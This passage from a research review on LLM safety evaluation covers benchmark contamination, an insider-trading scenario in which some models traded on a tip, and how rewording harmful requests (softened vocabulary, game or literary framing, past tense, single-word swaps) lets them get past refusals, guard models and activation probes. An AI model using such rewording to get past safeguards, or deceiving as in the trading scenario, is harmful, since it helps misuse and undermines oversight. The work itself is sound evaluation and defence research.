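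The average hides large differences between datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench at a fixed threshold. Subject matter may explain part of that difference, since HarmBench also contains requests for copyrighted text, which resemble little else in the collection.

These two figures also make performance look better than it is, because each set stayed in the training data while the other was left out. When Fomin left out both, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. HarmBench borrows from AdvBench, so training a probe on one helps it on the other. *JailbreakBench* (2024), another widely used set, has 100 harmful requests, of which 18% come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. So when a paper reports JailbreakBench as unseen data for a probe trained on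 AdvBench, some of that data was in the training set.

Fomin then trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising, because content alone is enough to distinguish an email from a request for a bomb recipe. The result shows that the probes could use differences between datasets as a shortcut for detecting harm, but not that they do. Fomin also identified 14 features of the model's internal states that predicted harm only when particular datasets were in the training data. Deleting them changed the AUC by just 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

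The gap is still hard to remove. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training the probe to ignore the source, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting the directions in the model's internal states that best predict the dataset. They changed the overall results on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the source-related directions made the results worse, whereas deleting random ones made almost no difference. Information about the source therefore seems to overlap with information about harm, so a developer can't simply remove the first without losing some of the second. Fomin did not search exhaustively for good settings, and another method may work better.

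Leave-one-dataset-out testing also exposes unstable thresholds. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another detector evaluation, Gate AI, that removes duplicates across datasets and then leaves out one dataset at a time to test whether a single threshold works across them.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of wording. If all the datasets come from people who write in the same way, leaving one out changes little, and the measured gap will be smaller than the gap in use. A large gap can also come from topic, length or format as easily as from wording. Separating these requires prompts on the same subjects. For example, JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter cannot pass by recognising the topic alone.

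### Published wording

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or text derived from them, appear in a model's training data. Anyone who has the training data can search it for them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a search of one set of safety training data, which contained 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520. The researchers dropped the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting their results.

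A model may have been trained on material derived from a prompt set even if a search finds no exact copies of the prompts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies leaves behind paraphrases, discussions of the questions, and synthetic text based on them. Experiments in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) support this. Models that take both images and text were trained on paraphrases chosen to share as few five-word sequences as possible with the original questions, and their scores on the originals still rose.

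Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to compare how a model behaves on the published wording with how it behaves on equivalent prompts. The Aithos Foundation, which studies the reliability of AI decisions, did this with a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released in November 2023. The model plays a trading agent at a struggling firm and receives a tip about a coming merger. Trading on the tip counts as a violation.

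Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, gave seven models 36 variations of the scenario, 300 times each. The GPT and Claude models never traded on the tip. The other four did, and each traded more often with the published wording than on average across the variations. The researchers had expected the reverse, since developers might have trained their models to behave well in a well-known scenario. They suggested that the variations had removed some subtle cue, or that the models had learned to imitate the misconduct described in the original paper. The original dataset carried a canary string, a marker that keeps a document out of training data only if developers filter for it.

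In *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Henselmans and Libert (2026) followed this up with 200 equivalents of the scenario in four classes of 50: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran each one 100 times on each model. The full analysis, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes the following pattern of violations.

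| Model | Much shorter | Published wording and similar lengths | Much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None | None |
| Llama 2 | Fewest | In between | Most |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
| Qwen 3 | Almost none | About 31% on the published wording, similar on its neighbours | Very few |
| Llama 3.3 | Almost none | Over 85% on the published wording, lower and erratic on its neighbours | Described as near zero in one passage and high in another |

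Aithos suspects that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were trained on the published scenario and that this made them more likely to fail on it. The evidence for this is weak, because some of the older models finished training before the scenario appeared and they also did worst near the published wording. Aithos reasonably suggests that the older models did so because the original happens to be close to a wording that reliably draws violations. We would expect this of a scenario that became known because a model misbehaved in it, and it could also explain the newer models' results.

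Qwen 3 is a poor example of the effect of memorised wording, because it failed about as often on other prompts of similar length. Only Llama 3.3 clearly did worse on the exact text, and its results are erratic in general. In the earlier study, its violation rate ranged from 43.0% to 88.3% when only the name of the trading firm changed.

Models respond differently to different wordings even when they have seen none of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed on a benchmark's original question but succeeded on a paraphrase, as well as the reverse, and warns that this can look like contamination. The effect of paraphrasing can also reverse between benchmarks. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) put harmful requests into template sentences in dozens of languages and then paraphrased the templates. On HarmBench, the paraphrases had a lower attack success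 rate than the main template for six of seven models, but on another benchmark, WildGuard, paraphrasing raised the rate.

A tester should therefore compare the published prompt's result with the full spread of results from equivalent prompts of the same length, rather than with their average. If the published prompt draws more violations than each of 100 equivalents, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 101. This would show that the wording is unusual, but not that the model has seen it before. Similar results wouldn't rule out earlier exposure either, since training on a paraphrase can affect the original and its equivalents alike.

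### Memorised wording and blunt wording

Contamination and bluntness are separate faults, because a new prompt can be as blunt as any in AdvBench and a natural-sounding one can have been circulating for years. A model may also detect that a prompt looks like a test even if the prompt was not in its training data.

Memorised wording can raise or lower a safety score, whereas blunt wording generally raises it. The score rises if developers include published requests in their safety training, paired with refusals. If the model was instead trained on papers and posts that show other models complying, it may copy them, which lowers the score. The overlap with BeaverTails shows that test prompts get into safety training. The insider-trading results are consistent with memorisation lowering the score but don't establish it.

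The two errors can therefore partly cancel out. Suppose a model would handle 80% of users' harmful requests safely. If blunt wording raises its score by 15 points and memorised failures lower it by 12, the reported figure is 83%, which is close to the true figure even though both errors are large.

Rewriting the prompts in indirect wording changes both things at once. To separate them, a tester also needs new blunt prompts that make the same requests as the published ones. With S for the share handled safely,

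S(published, blunt) − S(new, indirect) = [S(published, blunt) − S(new, blunt)] + [S(new, blunt) − S(new, indirect)]

The first bracket estimates the effect of the published text while holding bluntness roughly constant, though ordinary sensitivity to wording complicates this estimate, as it does the Aithos results. The second estimates the effect of bluntness by comparing prompts that are all new. Few studies include the new blunt prompts. Golchin and Wetter's own rewording experiment, for example, compares published blunt requests with new indirect ones, so the change it measures could include both effects.

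## Rewording requests while keeping their intent

Counting words or training a classifier can reveal habits of wording in a prompt set, but not how much they affect a model's score. To measure that effect, testers write the same request in two ways, send both versions to the same model, and check whether each answer gives what the original request asked for. If the model refuses the blunt version and answers the indirect one, the difference can't be due to the topic, which is the same in both.

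### Designing a fair comparison

Let a(i, w) be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request i in wording w, and 0 if it doesn't. For n requests, the effect of rewording is

effect = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [a(i, indirect) − a(i, blunt)]

which is simply the change in the attack success rate. The formula compares each request with itself, so a set with many difficult topics doesn't favour either wording.

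An indirect version of a request can become harmless, so testers have to check that it keeps the original intent. They can ask people or language models whether the two versions are requests for the same thing, or they can judge every answer against the original request. If a jealous boyfriend wants to read his girlfriend's chats, for example, only the second check would reveal that a reply about phone settings doesn't let him do so.

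Both versions of a request also need the same number of tries. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 15% over eight tries and 33% over 20, so giving the reworded version more tries than the original overstates the effect of wording.

Testers also need to decide whether the rewriter may see how the model responds. It is good practice to discard rewrites that change the meaning of the request, but discarding rewrites because the model refused them leaves only adversarial wording, selected for getting past refusals.

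### Three levels of bluntness

Karne's study meets most of these conditions. He started with 714 requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset for guard models. Claude Opus 5 rated the bluntness of each request from 1 to 10, assigned the original text to one of three bluntness levels, and wrote versions for the other two. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the results. A set of three passed only if both models confirmed that the intent was unchanged and the average of their bluntness ratings rose by at least two points from each level to the next.

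Of the 647 requests in the final set, 242 needed more than one attempt. Karne dropped 38 other requests because their versions did not differ in bluntness as intended, and 29 more, mostly about biology, because the rewriter refused to reword them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biological weapons.

The ratings also roughly show how benchmark authors write. Claude rated 335 of the 647 original requests blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect. The line between blunt and direct is uncertain, but about 98% of the originals stated their aim.

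Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, with its reasoning mode off and no standing instructions. He then repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows how many of the 647 requests each model answered at least once in eight tries.

| Wording | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 12 (1.9%) | 27 (4.2%) |
| Direct | 71 (11.0%) | 114 (17.6%) |
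| Indirect | 340 (52.6%) | 482 (74.5%) |

Gemma answered 60 of the requests (9.3%) in their original wording. In each of the three sources, it answered between 49% and 57% of the indirect versions and at most 4% of the blunt ones.

Karne describes the change on Gemma as 28-fold, but that ratio depends on just the 12 blunt requests that Gemma answered. Four more or four fewer would have made it 21-fold or 43-fold. The difference of about 51 percentage points is less sensitive to such small changes. Both measures count a request as answered if at least one of eight tries succeeded. On a single try, Gemma's average rate of answering indirect requests could be anywhere from 6.6%, if each answered request succeeded only once in eight tries, to 52.6%, if each succeeded every time. For blunt requests, the range is 0.2% to 1.9%.

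Gemma refused 344 requests all eight times they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 284 of these, it answered only the indirect version. Karne graded the answers against the original request with two published tools, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's scoring model. Both tools rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%).

Two human annotators checked the main steps. They compared 100 sets of three versions of a request. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in 100%. They also read 200 answers to requests that Gemma had refused when they were worded bluntly. They saw the original request beside each answer and did not know that a softer version might have produced it. One annotator rated 198 of the answers and found them all usable, and the other found 194 of 200 usable. This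 is strong evidence that the rewording kept the intent of the requests, though the annotators judged whether each answer delivered what the user wanted, not how dangerous it was.

The annotators were much less sure about the levels. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, so each annotator reversed direct and blunt in half the sets. Gemma still answered about six times as many direct requests as blunt ones, so it reacts to a difference that people don't reliably rank the same way. That difference may be the charged vocabulary and declared criminal intent that the instructions required in blunt versions.

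In the indirect versions, the rewriter could change the framing as well as the vocabulary, by presenting a request as hypothetical or fictional, attributing it to a third person, or giving an innocent pretext. The direct versions contain no such framing because the instructions asked for a plain statement of the act. The 9-point difference between the blunt and direct versions on Gemma is therefore the cleaner measure of the effect of wording. The other 42 points reflect both softer wording and any framing the rewriter added.

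Guard models and activation probes also flagged fewer of the indirect versions, so a filter in front of the model may not catch the ones the model misses.

### Moving the request into a game

Golchin and Wetter report even larger effects. Their method replaces alarming words with neutral ones and moves the request into an invented setting such as a video game. They wrote eight examples by hand, and GPT-5.1 used these to rewrite the rest. The first round of rewriting used no feedback from the ten tested models.

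| Prompt set | Prompts | Mean attack success, original | Mean attack success, first rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, without near-duplicates | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT, without AdvBench items | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The tested models included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and GLM 5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4 replacing Sonnet 3.7 on StrongREJECT. The effect appeared in every model. The lowest rate after the first rewrite was 70.5%, for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench.

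Rewriting the prompts also changed the models' rankings. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful answers to the original prompts, which tied for the best result, but it answered 95.65% of the rewritten ones harmfully, the worst result. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5%, tied for best, to 89%, the worst. A buyer comparing these models by their original scores would have learned little about how they handle the rewritten prompts.

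The rewriting changes the setting as well as the words, and Golchin and Wetter report only the combined effect, so these figures don't show the effect of natural wording alone. A model may answer because nothing in the text sounds criminal, or because the request appears to be for help with a game. Separating these explanations would require a version with softened words in a real setting, and ideally another with the original words in a fictional setting.

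They counted an answer to a rewritten prompt as a success only if it was unsafe with respect to the original intent and also practical in the real world, whereas an answer to an original prompt only had to be unsafe. This stricter test for rewritten prompts biases the results against their conclusion. However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so a mistake about what counts as the same request could affect both steps.

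On 100 answers, the judge agreed with the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% of the time on practicality. If most of those answers were unsafe, as most answers to the rewritten prompts were, a judge that called everything unsafe would also agree with the experts most of the time, so the safety figure may not show that the judge can tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The experts agreed with one another only 77% of the time on whether an answer was practical, which suggests that advice for a game is hard to grade as advice for real life.

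Golchin and Wetter then turned the method into an attack by having GPT-5.1 revise the prompts that had failed. After two to four more rounds, mean attack success reached 96.47% on AdvBench, 91.60% on HarmBench and 97.95% on StrongREJECT. These later figures measure what a persistent attacker can achieve.

### Replacing a single word

At the other extreme, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed only one word in each harmful request. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used the model's internal states to find the word that contributed most to a refusal, which was usually the word that named the harm. They then used another model to suggest synonyms without harmful associations, and replaced the word with one of these. Each model answered every version ten times.

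On harmful prompts from OR-Bench Toxic, this lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the reduction shrank with model size, from 19.5 points for the model with 2 billion parameters to 11.4, 9.1 and 7.6 points for those with 4, 9 and 27 billion. That pattern is not a general rule, and it doesn't establish that larger models are less affected by wording. On the harmful prompts from XSTest, a test that pairs harmless and harmful uses of the same words, the reduction was 17.8 points for the 2-billion model and 24.2 for the largest. XSTest has at most 100 harmful prompts and the margins of error are wide, so this difference doesn't show that larger models are more sensitive to wording either.

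Only 64% of the OR-Bench prompts could be softened in this way. Another quarter had no replacement word that kept the meaning without the harmful association, and the rest failed automatic checks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse, adding an unrelated harmful word to the end of 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. The added word did not make the requests clearer or more detailed, so this is good evidence that alarming vocabulary can trigger refusals by itself.

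### Earlier studies and more recent tests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 57% with one rewording of each, and to 88% when a success on any of 20 rewordings counted. The 57% is the fairer comparison, since the direct requests didn't get 20 tries. The success rates also depended on which model judged the responses. With 20 rewordings, they were 88% on GPT-4o and 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when GPT-4 was the judge, but 65% and 25% when Llama 3 was.

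A comparison with the future tense suggests that not every rewording works as well as the past tense. With 20 tries, questions about the future succeeded for 61% of requests on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The past tense seems to make a request look like a question about history. This partly changes the subject, because someone can want to know how people did something without wanting to do it.

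Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tried about 1,000 related questions for each of the same benchmark's 100 requests. In their main method, a model without safety training produced harmful answers, and GPT-4o wrote questions that those answers would fit. For 89% of the requests, at least one of these questions drew an unsafe answer from GPT-4o. With about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request instead, the figure was 67%.

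Those are results for the best of 1,000 questions. On average, about 22 of the paraphrases of each request worked, or roughly 2%, compared with about 36 of the questions that came from harmful answers. GPT-4o had refused all the original requests, so paraphrasing had an effect, but the model would nearly always have refused a paraphrase chosen at random. The judge also compared each answer with the new question rather than the original request, so some successes may have been answers to a different question. The prompts are not natural wording by the definition used here, because language models wrote them for a test. Addepalli and colleagues call them natural because nobody instructed the rewriter to defeat a safeguard.

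In SORRY-Bench (Xie et al., 2024), 20 rewordings changed models' refusal rates considerably, and models were inconsistent when requests used technical terms, uncommon dialects or languages with little training data. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), one model complied with 34.7% of the requests in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam, but only 15.6% in French, close to its rate for the original English. It complied slightly more often with requests in slang (21.8%) than with the originals, and slightly less often with role-play (16.1%), so slang added less than six points. Some ciphers almost eliminated compliance, apparently because the model couldn't decode them. These results fit the view that the style of a request matters less than whether it states its aim, although using a language the model knows poorly can matter a lot.

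In April 2026, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues published a larger test of leading models, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. They rewrote requests from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark, as literary or scholarly exercises and tried them on 31 models. Attack success rose from 3.84% with the original wording to about 55% with the rewritten prompts. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate after rewriting, at 16.73%, while OpenAI's and Qwen's were around 42% and several other developers' were above 65%.

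The leading models of early 2026 were therefore still vulnerable to rewording, but to very different degrees. The test is weaker evidence about ordinary indirect wording, because each prompt hides the request in elaborate text and gives the model an analytical task whose solution amounts to the harmful answer. Three models judged by majority vote whether an answer was unsafe, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also disguised the requests.

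Results like these go out of date because developers can train on any rewording they know about. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, attack success with 20 tries fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but attack success was still 24%.

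Protecting a model against one form of attack doesn't necessarily protect it against another. Strings of odd characters optimised on another model succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on the newer GPT-4o. According to the same judge, past-tense rewording succeeded for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. A current model may well resist every rewording described here, but a tester would still need new ones to find out whether it has learned to recognise the intent.

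### Is a softer request a milder request?

One objection to all these experiments is that the indirect version of a request asks for less than the original. If so, the model is right to answer it, and attack success rises because the request has changed, not because the model has a weakness.

The word-substitution study gives this objection its best support. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points on the OR-Bench prompts, but the share of harmful answers rose by at most 4 points, and by only 0.4 points for the largest model, so most of the prompts that were no longer refused evidently did not get harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also had two outside models check whether the edited prompts still made the same request, and these accepted only 58% and 71% of the substitutions. The outside models were somewhat strict, since one of them also rejected 14% to 19% of edits that replaced an unimportant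 word with a synonym. On the substitutions that both accepted, refusals fell by only 1 to 10 points.

The past-tense study shows signs of the same problem. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, had attack success rates of 78% and 84%, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the answers would be less useful to an attacker. For example, some explained in general how to write a certain kind of article when the original request was for the article itself.

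Karne's results are much harder to explain in this way, because his graders and annotators compared the answers with the original request. If we count only the requests that Gemma refused in all eight blunt tries and for which both graders found a harmful answer to a softer version, 297 of the 647 remain, or 46%. The answers also included serious offences. Gemma answered 52% of the indirect requests about violence and weapons, compared with 69% of those about fraud and 37% of those about sexual content.

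A subtler version of the objection accepts that the answers are the same but points out that the wording tells the model something about the user. Someone who announces a wish to rob a neighbour has removed all doubt, while someone who asks how such thefts happen may be worried about a parent. Suppose an answer is worth b to an innocent user and does harm h in the hands of a malicious one, and let m be the probability, given the wording, that the user is malicious. Answering does more good than harm if

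(1 − m) × b > m × h, or equivalently m < b ÷ (b + h)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the model should answer whenever fewer than half of the people who send that text are malicious. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, it should answer only when fewer than 1% are. So if the possible harm is modest, a model can be right to refuse a blunt request and answer an indirect one, even though the two answers would be identical.

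This argument probably covers some of Karne's requests but is unlikely to cover most of them. HarmBench was meant to exclude requests with an innocent reading, and Gemma still answered 54% of its requests when they were worded indirectly. However, some HarmBench items may have had no innocent reading only because they spelled out a criminal purpose, and softening them would bring the innocent reading back. Settling this would require estimating m for each indirect prompt, which depends on who sends such messages.

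Even where the model is right to answer, the original score is a poor guide to how it behaves in use. A malicious user who asks indirectly gets the same help as one whose request was never in the prompt set. Whether the developer should accept this is a policy question, and measuring how often the model refuses blunt prompts doesn't settle it.

### Rewrites are author-made wording too

In all these experiments, language models did most or all of the rewriting under instructions from the researchers, so the researchers still shaped the new prompts. Most of Karne's 647 indirect requests come from one model following one set of instructions, and Golchin and Wetter's rewrites imitate eight examples. The rewritten prompts may therefore have their own recurring patterns of wording.

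Karne's indirect versions are also long, with a median of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 20 for the direct ones. The rewriter had to preserve every detail of the request while avoiding the obvious words for it. People who hint at what they want may leave details out, and a vague question is more likely to get a vague and harmless answer. They may also spread a request over several messages, whereas each of Karne's prompts is a single message. Natural indirect wording could therefore draw more or fewer harmful answers than Karne's did, and we can't tell which from his experiment.

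The table separates results that mostly reflect wording from those that also reflect framing, a changed question or a search for prompts that work. Even in the first group, wording is not the only influence. The figures are not directly comparable because the models, judges and numbers of tries differ.

| Experiment | Result | Main type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one word replaced, eight models | Refusals down 8 to 23 points on OR-Bench Toxic, or 1 to 10 where both outside judges accepted the edit | Mostly wording |
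| Karne, blunt to direct, Gemma-4-31B | 1.9% to 11.0% answered within eight tries | Mostly wording |
| Addepalli and colleagues, average paraphrase, GPT-4o | 0% to about 2% | Mostly wording, though the judge did not see the original request |
| *PsychoSafe*, slang, one model | Compliance up by less than 6 points | Mostly wording |
| Karne, direct to indirect, Gemma-4-31B | 11.0% to 52.6% answered within eight tries | Wording and some framing |
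| Golchin and Wetter, first rewrite, ten models | 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench, 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench | Wording and a fictional setting |
| Galisai and colleagues, 31 models | 3.84% to about 55% | Heavy framing and an added task |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, one rewording, GPT-4o | 1% to 57% | Wording and a shift to a historical question |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, best of 20, GPT-4o | 1% to 88% | The same shift, plus repeated tries |
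| Addepalli and colleagues, best of about 1,000 paraphrases, GPT-4o | 0% to 67% | Wording and repeated tries |
| Addepalli and colleagues, best of about 1,000 questions based on harmful answers, GPT-4o | 0% to 89% | Added detail and repeated tries |
| Golchin and Wetter, final rewrite, ten models | 96.47% on AdvBench, 91.60% on HarmBench | Fictional setting and a search guided by failures |

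## Testing guard models and activation probes on softer wording

A company adds a guard model or an activation probe to catch harmful requests that its model fails to refuse. The model fails to refuse many more requests when the wording is softer, so a useful filter has to catch indirect requests too. The usual test counts how many prompts in a harmful set the filter flags. Most such sets consist largely of prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter catches the ones the model misses.

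### Recall on answered requests

Karne therefore sorts harmful requests by what the protected model does with them. He sends each one to the model without a filter, has a judge label the answers, and calculates

recall on answered requests = (answered requests that the filter flags) ÷ (all requests that the model answers)

If the model answers a share a of the requests, the filter's ordinary recall is a weighted average:

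recall = a × (recall on answered requests) + (1 − a) × (recall on refused requests)

Only the first term represents harmful answers that the filter prevents. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, flagged 94% of Karne's 647 blunt requests. His main model, Gemma-4-31B, answered only 12 of them, and the guard caught six of those. If it had caught none of the 12, its recall on all 647 would still have been about 93%.

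Results for whole systems similarly combine the guard's blocks with the model's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two and found that the guard accounted for only 41% to 45% of a guarded system's refusals when it read the text the attacker had actually sent. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses a measure like Karne's but stricter, because it counts detections only on cases that a judge labels harmful.

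Recall on refused requests is worth reporting, but separately. Some requests that the model refused in all eight tries would eventually have got an answer, and a flag may also alert the company to a user with bad intentions. Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing, which is nearly right if the aim is to prevent harmful answers.

A filter can have a high AUC but low recall on the harmful requests that the model answered. AUC measures how well the filter ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but it pools answered requests with refused ones and averages over all possible thresholds, whereas an operator uses only one. In Karne's experiment, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.98 on direct wording but caught only 35% of the answered requests.

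David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, isolate the effect of the threshold. They added ordinary typing errors to messages, about three characters in each, and tested a probe that reads the model's internal state at the end of the message. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the internal state there reduced the loss in recall from 12 points to 0.6.

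### Seven filters and three wordings

Karne tested four guard models and three filters that read Gemma's internal states. The linear probe reads the state at the end of the request, while the attention probe reads the whole input and learns how much weight to give each part. Latent Guard compares the state at the end of the request with the average states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each filter used the same threshold for all three wordings, set at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

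| Filter | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, direct | Flagged, indirect | Recall on refused indirect requests | Recall on answered indirect requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 79% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
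| Attention probe | 99% | 94% | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 72% | 44% | 66% | 24% |

As the wording became softer, all seven filters flagged fewer requests and Gemma answered more. Gemma answered 52.6% of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 would have reduced that to about 50%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the seven on this measure, to about 24%. In a test that used only blunt wording, gpt-oss-safeguard would have ranked last.

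Karne reports that the filters caught refused indirect requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. This ratio exaggerates differences when recall is very low. Llama Guard 3 has the highest ratio, but its recall differs by only 22 percentage points between refused and answered requests, compared with 49 for the attention probe. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the gap on indirect wording is small enough that it could be due to chance, and it disappeared when Karne used Qwen3-32B as the protected model. With direct wording, this guard did clearly worse on answered requests, catching 39% of them compared with 78% of refused ones. It also changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote of three runs.

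At a given level of bluntness, the answered requests might simply be milder than the refused ones. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Broad topic therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences in severity within a topic still could be. The fall in flag rates from blunt to indirect wording doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same requests in different wordings.

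Guard models catch more harmful requests when the threshold for flagging is looser. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. WildGuard missed 177 of these at a 1% false positive rate and 39 at a 10% rate. But few services could block one in ten harmless conversations, and even at that rate the four guard models missed more than a third of the 344 on average.

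### Combining filters

Operators often run several filters in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. If filter A misses a share m_A of the requests, filter B misses m_B, and their misses are independent, then

share missed by both = m_A × m_B

Two filters that each miss half would together miss a quarter. But each filter adds its own false alarms, so keeping their combined false-alarm rate at 1% requires a stricter threshold for each, which raises both miss rates, m_A and m_B.

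Karne compared all 21 pairs of the seven filters, flagging a request when either filter did, at a combined false positive rate of 1%. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 163 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard let through alone. All seven filters together let through 184. When Karne averaged two filters' scores instead, only one pair beat the best single filter, letting through 133.

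Karne attributes this to filters missing the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than independence would predict, but the excess was usually small. For the best pair, the prediction was 149, within the margin of error of the 163 measured. The stricter thresholds probably matter more. All seven filters do worse on soft wording, so their individual miss rates are already high, and combining them can't help much even if they fail independently.

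Safeguards of very different designs may not fail independently either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, one of which used no model, against attackers who knew the defence. Failures of different safeguards tended to coincide, but not detectably more than the results of two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. This may be because some harmful answers are easier to obtain than others, whatever the defence. Multiplying the safeguards' individual miss rates understated how much got past the full system wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, so an operator needs to test the combination itself.

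### Does bluntness look like harm?

Karne's explanation is that both the model and the filters treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, he took the average difference between Gemma's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts and measured how far each request lay in that direction. The 344 requests scored lower in the softer wording that Gemma answered than in blunt wording, by 3.8 times the standard deviation among ordinary conversations.

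Latent Guard sets a threshold of 2.1 units on the same scale. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2, so a filter based on a model's internal harm reading tends to miss the harmful requests that the model answers. Qwen3Guard is a separate model that doesn't use Gemma's internal states, but its harm reading also fell, by 2.1 units on its own scale.

These are correlations, so Karne also intervened. He took the indirect requests that Gemma answered, left their text unchanged, and altered Qwen3Guard's internal states as it read them:

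new state = old state + α × (average change from indirect to blunt wording)

The average came from the other half of the requests. The guard flagged 26% of the requests with no change (α = 0), 57% at α = 0.2, 91% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

That result alone is not very surprising, because the guard flags 99% of blunt harmful requests, and making an indirect request resemble them internally should make the guard flag it too. In a more informative variation, Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the guard's harm direction, and the guard still flagged 57% of the indirect harmful requests at α = 0.5. In another, he calculated the change from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless requests, and the guard flagged 70% of the indirect harmful requests. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from bluntness. The experiment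 covers only one guard, and Karne acknowledges that removing one direction may leave other information about harm in place.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found that the explanation depends on where a probe reads the model. They tested 38 probes and similar filters on 15 models, using harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. The output of filters that read the end of the user's request mostly reflected the request itself, not whether the particular model would refuse it. Simple classifiers trained on the text did about as well, which fits Karne's account that these filters respond to wording.

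Filters that read the model's activations just before it replies can do better. At that point, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false positive rate. It did so largely by detecting the model's decision to refuse, so it cannot provide an independent check on that decision. Part of its advantage came from labelling errors. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, and an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help.

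### Other shortcuts in safety filters

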